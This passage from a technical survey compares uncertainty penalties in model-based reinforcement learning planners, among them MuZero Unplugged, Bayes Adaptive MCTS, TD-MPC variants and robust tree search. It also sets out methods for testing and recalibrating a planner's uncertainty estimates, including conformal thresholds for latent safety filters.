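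With a penalty only at the root, the search runs as usual and the agent then picks the root action with the highest Q + βD. The ordinary search might send 90 of its 100 simulations to the risky continuation, which has the higher predicted value. The root action then has a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.91, so it scores 0.54. If a rival action is worth 0.8 with certainty, the root-only planner takes the rival. The planner with the penalty inside the tree takes the other action, which is better, and will then choose the safe continuation.

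The root-only version has practical advantages, however. It leaves the search unchanged, so the builder can compare several values of β after a single search. The search also keeps examining branches that look uncertain at first. A new leaf's standard deviation may fall from 1.0 to 0.3 once the search reaches better-known states beyond it, but a penalty inside the tree can steer simulations away before that happens.

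Subtracting a penalty inside the tree can push the scores of tried actions below 0. If the implementation gives untried actions a default score of 0, they will all rank above those tried actions, and the search will spend simulations on each of them. Rescaling the penalised scores to between 0 and 1 avoids this. The agent should also take the most visited action instead of sampling from the visit counts, because sampling occasionally picks an action that the search rarely visited because of its uncertainty.

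Penalising the value targets is riskier. D already covers the whole future, so one subtraction is enough, but a value head trained on its own later estimates subtracts D again at every step. If D is 0.2 everywhere, the discount is 0.9 and each target looks one step ahead, the learned value ends up 2.0 too low instead of 0.2. Leaving the targets unpenalised is also a problem, because an ordinary search favours overestimated actions and passes their values to the value head. Because EMCTS keeps Q and D separate, an implementation could select branches with a negative β but train the value head on plain Q, which would partly avoid both problems.

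Oren and colleagues suggest running EMCTS with a negative β to improve Reanalyze for offline learning, training on lower-bound value targets to reduce overestimation, and giving uncertain values less weight in the training loss. Their experiments test only exploration, so they provide no evidence about how well a negative β works. Other researchers have tested planners that share some features with this proposal.

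### MuZero without a penalty

The natural baseline is MuZero trained offline with no penalty. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) calls this agent MuZero Unplugged. It learns entirely from the searches Reanalyze runs on stored states, and makes no adjustment for actions missing from the data.

MuZero Unplugged learned from 200 million frames of each of 46 Atari games, recorded while an older agent, DQN, was learning to play. It reached a median normalised score of 265%, compared with 156% for the best competing method, which uses a value function to filter out bad actions. It matched or beat the agent that had produced the data in 44 of the games. Search helped at decision time as well as in training. With the same trained network, sampling from the policy head scored 203%, picking the action with the highest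 value scored 240%, and tree search scored 265%.

A planner can therefore do very well offline without a penalty when it has a lot of data. The DQN data probably helped, since it includes play from many stages of training. The policy prior also keeps the search near familiar actions.

Results with less data are more mixed. The table compares MuZero Unplugged with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a model-free method trained to assign low values to unfamiliar actions. One percent of the data is 2 million frames.

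| Game | MuZero Unplugged, 1% | CQL, 1% | MuZero Unplugged, 10% | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 27,221 | 592 | 40,554 | 156 |
| Breakout | 252 | 61 | 486 | 269 |
| Pong | −16.2 | 19.3 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Q*bert | 6,953 | 14,012 | 16,818 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 4,964 | 779 | 8,556 | 3,674 |

With 1% of the data, MuZero Unplugged was far ahead in three games but lost badly at Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Ten times as much data removed most of the gap in Pong. This is consistent with errors from limited data misleading the search in that game, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of caution. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues left the combination of their agent with an uncertainty penalty to future work.

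Deep search may not be necessary for such results. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree with a one-step rollout and outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the Atari benchmark. It reached a normalised score of 150% in one hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged. A one-step rollout is itself cautious because model errors have little room to accumulate, but it also avoids other problems of searching with few simulations.

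MuZero's approach has done worse on continuous control. Chen and colleagues trained Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero variant, offline on 12 data sets from simulated robots. It scored far below methods designed for offline learning, despite needing more computation than most of them. They point out that it uses a single latent model and ignores uncertainty, and that it trains the model and the policy together, which makes learning harder. The comparison doesn't show which of these caused the low scores.

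### Bayes Adaptive MCTS

Chen and colleagues' own planner searches a tree with a penalty, but it is not a latent planner because its models predict the robot's actual state variables. An ensemble of 6 to 13 models learns the transitions and rewards from the fixed data set. The planner tracks the probability that each member is right, starting with equal probabilities. After each transition, it multiplies each member's probability by the density that member assigned to the transition, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two members start at 50% and assign densities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new probabilities are 80% and 20%.

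This adaptation helps when at least one member is accurate. Replaying imagined rollouts in the true simulator showed that it reduced the overall prediction error on 10 of the 12 data sets. But in some regions no member generalises well, and a belief over wrong models is no protection there. Chen and colleagues therefore also penalise the reward of each transition:

$$\tilde r = r-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}_i\!\left[r^i+\gamma Q(s'^i,a')\right].$$

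Here rⁱ and s′ⁱ are member i's predicted reward and next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and λ corresponds to −β. All members share one value function Q, so the formula leaves out uncertainty about Q itself.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, an ordinary tree search can maximise the penalised return without a separate backup for uncertainty. The search can't list all of the robots' continuous actions, so each node starts with a few sampled ones and adds more as its visit count grows, up to a limit of 10 or 20. Chen and colleagues prove that the value at the root converges to the best value in the penalised model, apart from a discounted error at the leaves. More simulations therefore can't make up for a penalty that is too small.

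The planner runs only during training, on about 10% of the imagined states, with 50 simulations per search. A policy network learns from the results and then acts without search. The experiments therefore test penalised search as a way to train a policy, not to choose actions at decision time.

Scores on the 12 data sets are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. The method averaged 80.3 over three seeds, and the best competing method averaged 76.5. An ablation on a simpler code base compared versions with and without a penalty borrowed from an earlier method.

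| Version | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over the ensemble, no search | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Belief and tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| Belief and tree search, with a policy trained to imitate the search | 74.6 | 68.0 |

The penalty helped more than the search did, adding 13.9 points to the version with tree search, while tree search added 3.4 points to the penalised agent. The penalty had its largest effect on a data set of mixed medium and expert behaviour for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where removing it cut the score from 76 to 27. On four of the 12 data sets, though, the version with tree search did slightly to moderately better without the penalty.

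Chen and colleagues also tested the planner on three control problems for a tokamak, a device that confines plasma for nuclear fusion. They used a learned model of a real tokamak as the environment. The average return, measured as negative tracking error, was −20.6 with tree search and −28.0 without it. Both versions used the uncertainty penalty, so this result supports the search and not the penalty.

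### Penalised planning in a latent space

Feng and colleagues' planner is the closest match to a penalty at decision time with a latent model. It builds on TD-MPC, which, like MuZero, has an encoder, a latent transition function and heads for reward, value and policy. Instead of searching a tree, it samples many action sequences of the same length, scores each with the model, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. The score of a sequence of h steps is

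$$\hat R=\gamma^h\left(Q(z_h,a_h)-\lambda u_h\right)+\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\left(r_t-\lambda u_t\right),$$

where z is the latent state and u is the standard deviation across a small ensemble of value functions at that step.

The formula subtracts uncertainty about the whole future at every step. With h = 5, no discounting, λ = 1 and u = 0.2 throughout, the total penalty is 1.2, six times the uncertainty at any one state. This overcounting does little harm when all candidates have the same length, because it affects them similarly. In a tree, where leaves lie at different depths, it would favour short branches. A tree search should penalise each reward for its own uncertainty and apply the value penalty only at the leaf.

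The value functions are also trained cautiously, with targets that use only actions in the data. This prevents an overestimated action from raising the value of the state before it. Feng and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the planner still evaluates unfamiliar actions when choosing what to do.

They pretrained the model on recorded data, then used it to collect up to 20 trials on a real robot arm with camera observations. The table shows success rates over 18 trials with two seeds.

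| Task | Plain TD-MPC, before new trials | Plain TD-MPC, after 20 | Feng and colleagues' method, before new trials | Feng and colleagues' method, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% | 78% | 72% | 89% |
| Pick | 0% | 28% | 0% | 50% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 61% | 11% | 78% |

On a version of the picking task with unfamiliar distracting objects, the method's success rate rose from 22% to 67% in 20 trials. The method never succeeded when the object had a new colour. In simulation, its average score over nine tasks was 46.0 before fine-tuning and 84.7 after it, compared with 11.8 and 55.1 for plain TD-MPC. Plain TD-MPC still ended with higher scores on three of the tasks.

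These comparisons test the whole method, which also differs from plain TD-MPC in how it trains the value functions and policy and in how it samples old and new data. They therefore don't measure the penalty's separate contribution, but they do show that a latent planner with a penalty can still learn quickly once new data arrive. Feng and colleagues kept λ constant and expected the planner to become less cautious as new data reduced the disagreement among the value functions.

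*TD-MPC2* (2023) adopted the same kind of penalty for models trained on many tasks at once, with one coefficient for all tasks. The penalty applies only during planning, so it requires no extra model updates, and training can continue with the same settings when an agent moves from fixed data to live experience.

### Planning for the worst case

Another cautious approach is to assume that the environment will turn out as badly as a set of plausible models allows. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, built this assumption into the backup of a tree search. The value of an action is

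$$Q(s,a)=R_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s'),$$

where P̂ is the estimated distribution over next states, D here is a distance between distributions, and ρ is the largest deviation the planner allows for. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If the plausible models can move 0.1 of the probability, the planner values the action at 0.7 before discounting.

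The planner assumes the worst case separately at every node, so caution compounds with depth. A plan with ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 has a 35% chance of success. If the planner lowers each probability to 0.8, its estimate falls to 11%. The search still gives rarely visited actions the usual bonus during selection.

The tests used a simulator whose probabilities differed from those of the environment where the agent later acted. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and sometimes slips. For all planners, the simulator's slip probability was 0.3.

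| Planner | Success with real slip probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Worst case, total variation distance | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Worst case, chi-squared distance | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Worst case, Wasserstein distance | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The averages cover 100 seeds. The robust planners' advantage is as striking when the simulator is exactly right (the middle column) as when it is wrong. With a correct model and enough search, an ordinary planner should do at least as well as a cautious one, so the standard search may not have converged. If it didn't, some of the improvement came from the altered backup rather than from protection against model error.

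The Gambler's Problem, in which an agent has to reach a target sum through a series of bets, shows this protection more clearly. When the simulator gave each bet at least a 50% chance of winning, the standard search learned to stake a large amount at once, which failed badly when the real odds were lower. The robust planners placed smaller bets in sequence.

This method searches a tree over a given simulator, so it has no learned model or latent state. It also used the same ρ for every transition, whereas epistemic uncertainty depends on the amount of data. A planner with a learned model would need a larger ρ for rarely observed transitions, which again requires estimating uncertainty. A MuZero-style model also predicts a single successor, so it has no distribution over next states to perturb.

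### A lower confidence bound at the root

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, apply the penalty only at the root. Their agent solves physics puzzles from images. A vision-language model proposes up to 32 distinct actions, and a second model, trained on two of the puzzle environments, predicts each action's probability of success. For three environments where small changes have large effects, the second model makes eight predictions with different amounts of sampling randomness. The score is the mean of these predictions minus 0.2 standard deviations. The PUCT rule decides which actions to evaluate again.

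The search never goes below the root, and the world model predicts a probability from images instead of unrolling latent states. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the penalty can't exceed 0.1, which means it can change the decision only between actions with similar predictions. All eight predictions come from the same weights, so they can all be wrong in the same way, much like those of ensemble members that share a trunk.

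Adding the world model and search to the larger policy raised success from 69% to 71% in a pool game and from 17% to 21% in the game Cut the Rope. In Kinetix, which requires fine control of motors and thrusters, success fell from 19.2% to 19.0%. These figures compare agents with and without the whole search, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

In the other three environments, Xu and colleagues instead scored each action by adding its own predicted success, weighted 0.75, to the average predicted success of slightly altered versions of it, weighted 0.25. An action with a predicted success of 0.9 whose altered versions average 0.3 scores 0.75, so it ranks below an action for which both values are 0.8. This method protects against small errors in prediction or execution, but it does not estimate how much data supports the prediction.

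The table compares these planners with a cautious MuZero-style search.

| Planner | Searches a tree | Latent model | Where caution enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Unplugged | Yes | Yes | No explicit penalty |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, during training | No | Penalised rewards |
| Feng and colleagues | No, samples action sequences | Yes | Every step and the final value |
| Dam, Panaganti and colleagues | Yes | No | Worst case in the backup |
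| Xu and colleagues | Root only | No | Score of each root action |

None of these five combines a tree, a latent model and a penalty at decision time, so the evidence for a negative β in MuZero is indirect. The strongest evidence is Chen and colleagues' ablation, which removed only the penalty.

### The case against explicit caution

A penalty can also stop an agent from finding out that an unfamiliar action is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on these data disagrees roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, whatever the second one pays.

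They propose maximising the average return over the plausible models instead of guarding against the worst one. The agent's choices also depend on what has happened since it started acting, so it can try the second machine and adapt. Suppose it has 100 plays and spends the first ten on the second machine. If that machine pays 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent wins 90 times on average, compared with 50 if it had only played the first machine. If the second machine pays 10% of the time, the agent switches back and wins 46 times on average.

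Exploration is worthwhile in this calculation because a bad trial does little harm. For a robot near a cliff, a single failed trial may end the episode before the robot can use what it learned. The agent also needs enough time to benefit from exploring. MuZero's search treats the model's predictions as fixed, so it assigns no value to what a trial would reveal. Removing the penalty alone would therefore not reproduce the behaviour in the example.

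Ni and colleagues also question the usual practice of keeping imagined rollouts short. A rollout of H steps multiplies the final value estimate by γ^H. With a discount γ of 0.99, an overestimate of 10 in that value adds 9.5 to the return after five steps, but only 0.8 after 256. Long rollouts can therefore reduce overestimation without an uncertainty penalty if the predicted rewards are accurate.

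The NEUBAY algorithm trains a policy on rollouts that often last 64 to 512 steps. It performed about as well as the leading cautious methods across 33 data sets and beat the previous best results on seven. It did best with low-quality data, and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. These results are good evidence that an explicit penalty isn't always necessary.

But NEUBAY still relies on an uncertainty estimate that rises where the model is wrong, because it stops a rollout when ensemble disagreement crosses a threshold. Its argument for long rollouts is also hard to apply to MuZero, whose model is unrolled for only five steps in training. Beyond five steps, errors in the predicted rewards may outweigh the benefit of discounting the final value.

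Chen and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that averaging over models is enough. Like NEUBAY, their planner maintains a belief over an ensemble and adapts it to experience, yet removing the penalty lowered its average score from 74.5 to 60.6. The two findings are compatible because NEUBAY was designed to work without a penalty, with long rollouts and a memory suited to adaptation, whereas Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from a system they had tuned to use one.

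A stronger objection is that the penalty weight λ needs tuning. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 100, depending on the data set. A large penalty can make the agent repeat the behavior in the data, while a small one can let model errors affect its choices. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reports the same trade-off when training a walking robot's policy, where a larger penalty brought imagined returns closer to simulated ones but lowered the imagined reward.

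The best value of λ can also change after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that ranged from optimistic to cautious. The most cautious did best when the task was the same as in the agent's training data, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. Finding the right λ for a new task would require training and testing a policy for each candidate value, so the method trains a varied set of policies in advance and learns which to use in each state.

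Planning makes the penalty easier to adjust. Changing a penalty in the value targets requires retraining the network. A penalty applied inside the tree or at the root affects only the current decision, so a developer can try several values of β with the same network. Choosing among them still requires some evidence of how the resulting actions turn out, which an agent with only a fixed data set may not have.

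## Testing a planner's uncertainty estimates before relying on them

A builder with a simulator can test how far to trust a planner's uncertainty estimates before the planner acts on them. The test compares the value estimates at the root of the search with the returns that the same actions actually produce, then checks whether the size of the errors matches the stated uncertainty. *HopCast* notes that when the two don't match, a planner like PETS chooses action sequences that are too optimistic or too conservative.

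### Deciding what the root value should predict

The value of a root action is an average over the continuations the search visited, each of which ends with the value head's estimate. The closest real quantity is the discounted return from taking that action and then letting the same agent finish the episode. The agent should keep the same network, number of simulations and β throughout, because the uncertainty estimate changes with β.

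The agent's real return may exceed the root value even if the model is perfect, because the agent searches again from a new observation after each real move and can abandon a continuation that has turned out badly. To measure this gap, the builder can run the same search with the simulator in place of the learned dynamics and rewards. Any remaining error comes from the value head or from the mismatch between the search and the agent's later play.

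The builder also has to choose how many steps of reward to count. With a discount of 0.997, rewards more than 1,000 steps away still make up 5% of a steady return, so if a test episode is cut short, an accurate value estimate can look too high. He and colleagues used a fixed-horizon measure that leaves out the value head. This helps to locate a fault, but the planner acts on the full value, so the builder needs to test that as well. He and colleagues also caution against comparing errors between training stages when each stage has its own test states, a problem that using a fixed set of test states avoids.

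### Measuring the true return

For each test state, the builder saves the simulator, takes an action, lets the agent play on and records the return. Restoring the saved state allows the same test for every other action. In a random environment one return is mostly luck, so the builder repeats the run m times with new random seeds and takes the mean, $\bar G$. If s is the standard deviation of the m returns and D is the planner's stated standard deviation, the normalised error is

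$$z=\frac{Q-\bar G}{\sqrt{D^2+s^2/m}}.$$

The term s²/m accounts for the noise left in the mean. Suppose D is 1 and returns have a standard deviation of 4. After 16 runs, the mean has a standard error of 1, so dividing by D alone would make the errors look 41% larger than the planner stated, even if its uncertainty estimate were perfect. Including s²/m removes that bias, but the test remains weak while the noise is as large as the uncertainty being tested. With 400 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2.

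In a card game, restoring the simulator also restores the opponent's hand, but the agent's value averages over every hand the opponent might hold. The builder therefore has to redraw the hidden cards before each run, consistent with what the agent has seen. With a physical robot, restoring a state may be impossible. Logged returns can then be used to check whether values are right on average for the actions the robot took, but they provide no evidence about actions it didn't take.

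### Checking coverage

If the estimates are calibrated, the normalised errors average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. If the errors are also roughly normal, about 90% of them lie between −1.64 and 1.64. A mean far from 0 indicates bias, and a standard deviation far from 1 indicates that the uncertainty estimates are too large or too small. With 200 independent test states, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a result of 84% would be a clear warning of miscalibration.

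States from the same episode are correlated, so a thousand states from ten episodes may amount to only a few dozen independent tests. The builder should also repeat the test on agents trained from different random seeds, because all the errors come from one trained network.

With Epistemic MCTS, the normalised errors should have a standard deviation somewhat below 1, because the method assumes the worst case for correlations between simulations. In the earlier example, it estimated an uncertainty of 0.775 when the true value, with a correlation of 0.5, was 0.55, so the normalised errors would have a standard deviation of 0.71. The margin is deliberate, and the builder can keep it or remove it by rescaling the estimates.

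Good overall coverage can hide a failure in part of the tree. Suppose 80% of the tested nodes are shallow and their 90% intervals contain the true return 98% of the time, while the deep nodes' intervals contain it only 60% of the time. Combined coverage is then 90.4%, very close to the 90% target. To test coverage at each depth k, the builder follows the same k actions in the model and in the simulator, then compares the value in the tree with the true return from the state reached in the simulator. This also shows whether uncertainty falls while the error grows, as *Biased Dreams* found in another family of models.

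Unfamiliar starting states need a separate test, and the builder should not use the planner's own uncertainty to pick them, because any states the estimator overlooks would also be left out of the test. It is better to close off part of the environment during training. Wen and colleagues sealed one room of a maze until training ended, then measured how often an uncertainty score was higher for a view of the new room than for a view of a familiar one, where chance is 50%. In DreamerV3, the rate was 33% for disagreement among latent predictors and 31% for the entropy of the prediction. Both scores tended to rate the new room as more familiar than the old ones, probably because its walls looked like those in the training rooms. The rate was 77% for LucidWM's doubt score and 83% for latent disagreement in EMERALD, a transformer model, so results for one architecture don't reliably predict results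 for another.

### Coverage for the action the search chose

The test should compare the action the search chose with a random action from the same root, because the action with the highest estimated value also tends to be the most overestimated. Suppose a root has ten actions of equal true value, the errors in their estimates are independent and standard normal, and the planner correctly reports a standard deviation of 1 for each. For an action picked at random, the estimate minus 1.64 is a valid lower bound 95% of the time.

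The bound holds for the best-looking action only if all ten errors are below 1.64. The probability of that is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

On average, the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 too high. Although each estimate is calibrated, the 95% bound fails 40% of the time for the action the planner takes. With the 18 actions of some Atari games, the bound would fail 60% of the time, and the average overestimate would be 1.82.

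Subtracting 1.64 standard deviations from all ten scores doesn't change which action the planner chooses, since it lowers every score equally. It brings the winner's average score slightly below the true value, but the score is still too high in 40% of cases. A 95% bound on the chosen action would require a penalty of 2.57 standard deviations. A penalty can change the choice only where the estimated uncertainty differs between actions, so an estimator that returns nearly the same figure for every action gives a cautious planner little protection.

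The overestimate is smaller in most real searches than in this example. Errors common to all actions don't affect which action is chosen, so with a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the average overestimate falls to 1.09. It also shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest. But a tree search favours high estimates at every node, not only the root, and the overestimates can build up along a path. If normalised errors are around 0 for random actions and well above 0 for chosen actions, selection is the likely cause of the overestimate.

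### Two baselines

A builder can compare the planner's coverage under its learned novelty score with its coverage under the best novelty signal available, such as the visit counter that Oren and colleagues ran in the true simulator. If coverage is good with true counts and poor with the learned score, the learned score is at fault. If coverage is poor with both, the builder should check the leaf uncertainty, the backup, and the transition errors that the backup leaves out.

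The other comparison assigns every value the same uncertainty, set to the typical error on separate data. Coverage alone may not distinguish this constant from a useful estimate. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the values and 3 for the other half. A constant of 2.24 gives 90% intervals that contain the true value 89% of the time, although they are far too wide for the first half and too narrow for the second.

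A score that rewards accurate sizes separates them. For normal errors, the builder can average

$$\ln D+\tfrac12 z^2$$

over the test states, where lower is better. The constant scores 1.30 and the correct standard deviations score 1.05. An estimator that can't beat the constant adds computation without adding information.

Search depth and movement in the scene can also be mistaken for uncertainty. Wen and colleagues' filtering experiment showed this for depth, and Hansen and Wang's test across 200 tasks showed it for movement. Hansen and Wang's three signals had rank correlations of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of imagined video, but the raw versions also rose whenever a lot was moving in the scene. Dividing each signal by the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next made it a better predictor of failure. A builder should check that an uncertainty estimate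 still helps among states with similar depth and activity.

### Getting the order right and getting the size right

An estimator may rank errors correctly but get their sizes wrong. If three values have true standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4, then estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are in the right order, and multiplying β by ten corrects for their size. Estimates of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 are also in the right order, but no single β can correct them because their ratios are wrong.

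An exploration bonus may only need uncertainty estimates that rank places correctly, because it has to send the agent to less familiar places before familiar ones, and real visits correct a bad scale over time. A risk limit, such as "act only if the chance of losing more than 5 points is below 5%", also requires the actual size of the likely error. If the estimate were half the correct size, the agent would act as if the standard deviation of the loss were 3 when it is 6.

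*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) contains the most detailed comparison of uncertainty penalties with true model error. The researchers trained ensembles on recorded data from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and measured how well each penalty correlated with the squared error of the predicted next state. One test used data that other policies had collected. For the other, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded the imagined states and actions into the real simulator to find the true next states. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

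| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
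| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The drop from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah is the most useful warning for planning. The penalty became less informative on rollouts of policies that had learned to exploit the model, and tree search could cause the same problem because it also looks for high predicted returns. Hopper showed no such drop, so it is not inevitable. Both settings test one-step errors from a given state in models that predict physical variables, so a good result would not guarantee that the penalties track error over a long latent rollout.

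Penalties that ranked states similarly also differed in size. On the exploitative Hopper rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation and the largest predicted noise level had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.73, but their linear correlations, which depend on size as well as order, were only 0.55 and 0.48. Many of the noise penalty's values were close to its maximum. In Lu and colleagues' automatic search for the best settings, the ensemble variance performed well on HalfCheetah but never on Hopper. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it ranks states in essentially the same order. A cautious planner can therefore fail because of how the penalty's values are spread, even when the penalty ranks states well.

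They also tested the penalties as alarms for the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation ranked one of these errors above an ordinary one 93% of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, was 25 times better than chance but only 0.25, so about three alarms in four would be false. A planner that stops for help at each alarm would need a much better detector, despite the 93% figure.

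### Recalibrating on held-out data

If the uncertainty estimates are the wrong size but their ranking is informative, the builder can correct them with data held out from training. The simplest correction multiplies every D by the standard deviation of the normalised errors. If that standard deviation is 2.5, a stated uncertainty of 0.4 becomes 1.0. A more flexible method adjusts the probabilities assigned to the planner's intervals. If 90% of held-out returns fall inside the nominal 99% intervals, the planner should use those intervals when it needs 90% coverage.

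In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) applied calibration to planning with learned models. They argued that the model's probabilities should match the observed frequencies of the events it predicts, and added a recalibration step that works with any model-based agent. On HalfCheetah, their agent achieved then state-of-the-art results with half as many samples as the leading method.

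Recalibration can't add information that the estimates lack. If the deep estimates are too small, scaling all the tree's estimates by one factor will make the shallow ones too large, so the builder may need a separate factor for each range of depths. Recalibration also can't correct shared errors that the held-out data don't expose. The builder needs to test the fitted correction on data that weren't used to fit it.

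Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the planner produces a value estimate Q and an uncertainty estimate D at each of 99 test states. For 90% coverage, the method divides the absolute error in Q at each state by D and takes the 90th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 2.4, the interval Q ± 2.4D will contain the true return for a new state at least 90% of the time. This holds even if D is a poor estimate, though the intervals may then be too wide to be useful. The guarantee requires the new state to be exchangeable with the test states, meaning that swapping it with any of them wouldn't change their joint distribution.

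### A conformal threshold for a latent safety filter

A latent safety filter uses a learned latent model to check a robot's next action and overrides it if it could lead to failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one on a Dreamer model. A value function estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The filter also counts an imagined transition as a failure if the model's uncertainty about it is too high. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the uncertainty score compares the spread of the combined predictions with the average spread within each member's prediction, which removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty.

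The conformal threshold is the score above which a step counts as too uncertain. Steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so Seo and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories. For a task in which a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, they took 100 held-out trajectories and found the 95th percentile of the uncertainty scores in each. They set the threshold at the 96th smallest of those 100 values. For a new trajectory from the same distribution, there is then at least a 95% chance that 95% of its steps stay below the threshold.

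This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that stay below the threshold, because the calibration data contain only familiar transitions and the method does not use prediction errors. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Seo and colleagues used 500 trajectories for a simulated car, 100 for the blocks and 30 for a real game of Jenga. By their formula, the coverage from one set of each size varies around its target with a standard deviation of about 1, 2 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

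The car experiment shows how much the threshold matters. The training data contained no failures, so the filter had to identify the dangerous region from uncertainty alone.

| Threshold | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

Setting the threshold too high was far more harmful than setting it too low. In the block task, across 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with the full method. A variant whose score mixed in aleatoric uncertainty failed only 18% of the time, so it would rank best if only failures were counted, but it often did nothing and left the task unfinished in 28% of trials, compared with 8% for the full method.

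### When the planner leaves the calibration data

A planner's choice of actions can break exchangeability. If the builder calibrates on random actions, the actions the planner chooses will have larger overestimates than those in the calibration data, as in the ten-action example. If the builder calibrates with β = 0 and then deploys the planner with β = −1, the agent will visit different states from those it visited during calibration. The calibration data should therefore come from the complete planner with its final settings, and each data point should be the action chosen by one search. Any later change to β, the network or the number of simulations requires new calibration data.

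Uncertainty estimates can also miss changes in the environment after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested Seo and colleagues' filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside. The ensemble had plenty of training data for those positions and actions, but that data came from the original dynamics. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether a learned value agrees with a target computed from the same model. Its error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The implicit value ensemble has the same weakness.

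Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the next observation. Their filter considers all latent states within some radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius by adjusting a target miss rate after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

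where a miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. A fixed upper limit on the radius comes from calibration trajectories.

One study replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. When the model received observations ten steps old, the study's own filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others.

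The method's formal guarantee is weak over short runs. With Cao and Bansal's settings for their simulated arm, up to 47% of the errors in a 100-step run could exceed the radius without violating the bound, which holds with 95% probability. The upper limit also relies on exchangeability, and they point out that the filter can break this condition if its recovery actions are missing from the calibration set. The method also widens the radius only after it observes an error. A MuZero-style agent could use the same feedback after each move, but it would have to measure the mismatch in reward and value instead of latent distance, and it would have no observations to check the deeper steps of its search.

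### Symptoms and likely causes

| Test result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are too large by the same factor at every depth | Wrong scale | Multiply D by one factor and test again on new data |
| Coverage is good near the root and poor deeper down | Correlated errors along the path, or rollouts drifting into familiar regions | Add standard deviations along the path; if coverage stays poor, suspect drift |
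| Random actions have unbiased values but chosen actions are overestimated | Selection | Calibrate on chosen actions |
| Random actions are overestimated too | Biased value head or optimistic rollouts | Rerun the search with the simulator in place of the model |
| Real returns exceed root values, even with the simulator in the search | The agent improves its plan as it goes, or the value head is too low | Test the value head separately |
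| Coverage is good with true visit counts and poor with learned novelty | Latent states hide what is new | Change the input to the novelty estimator |
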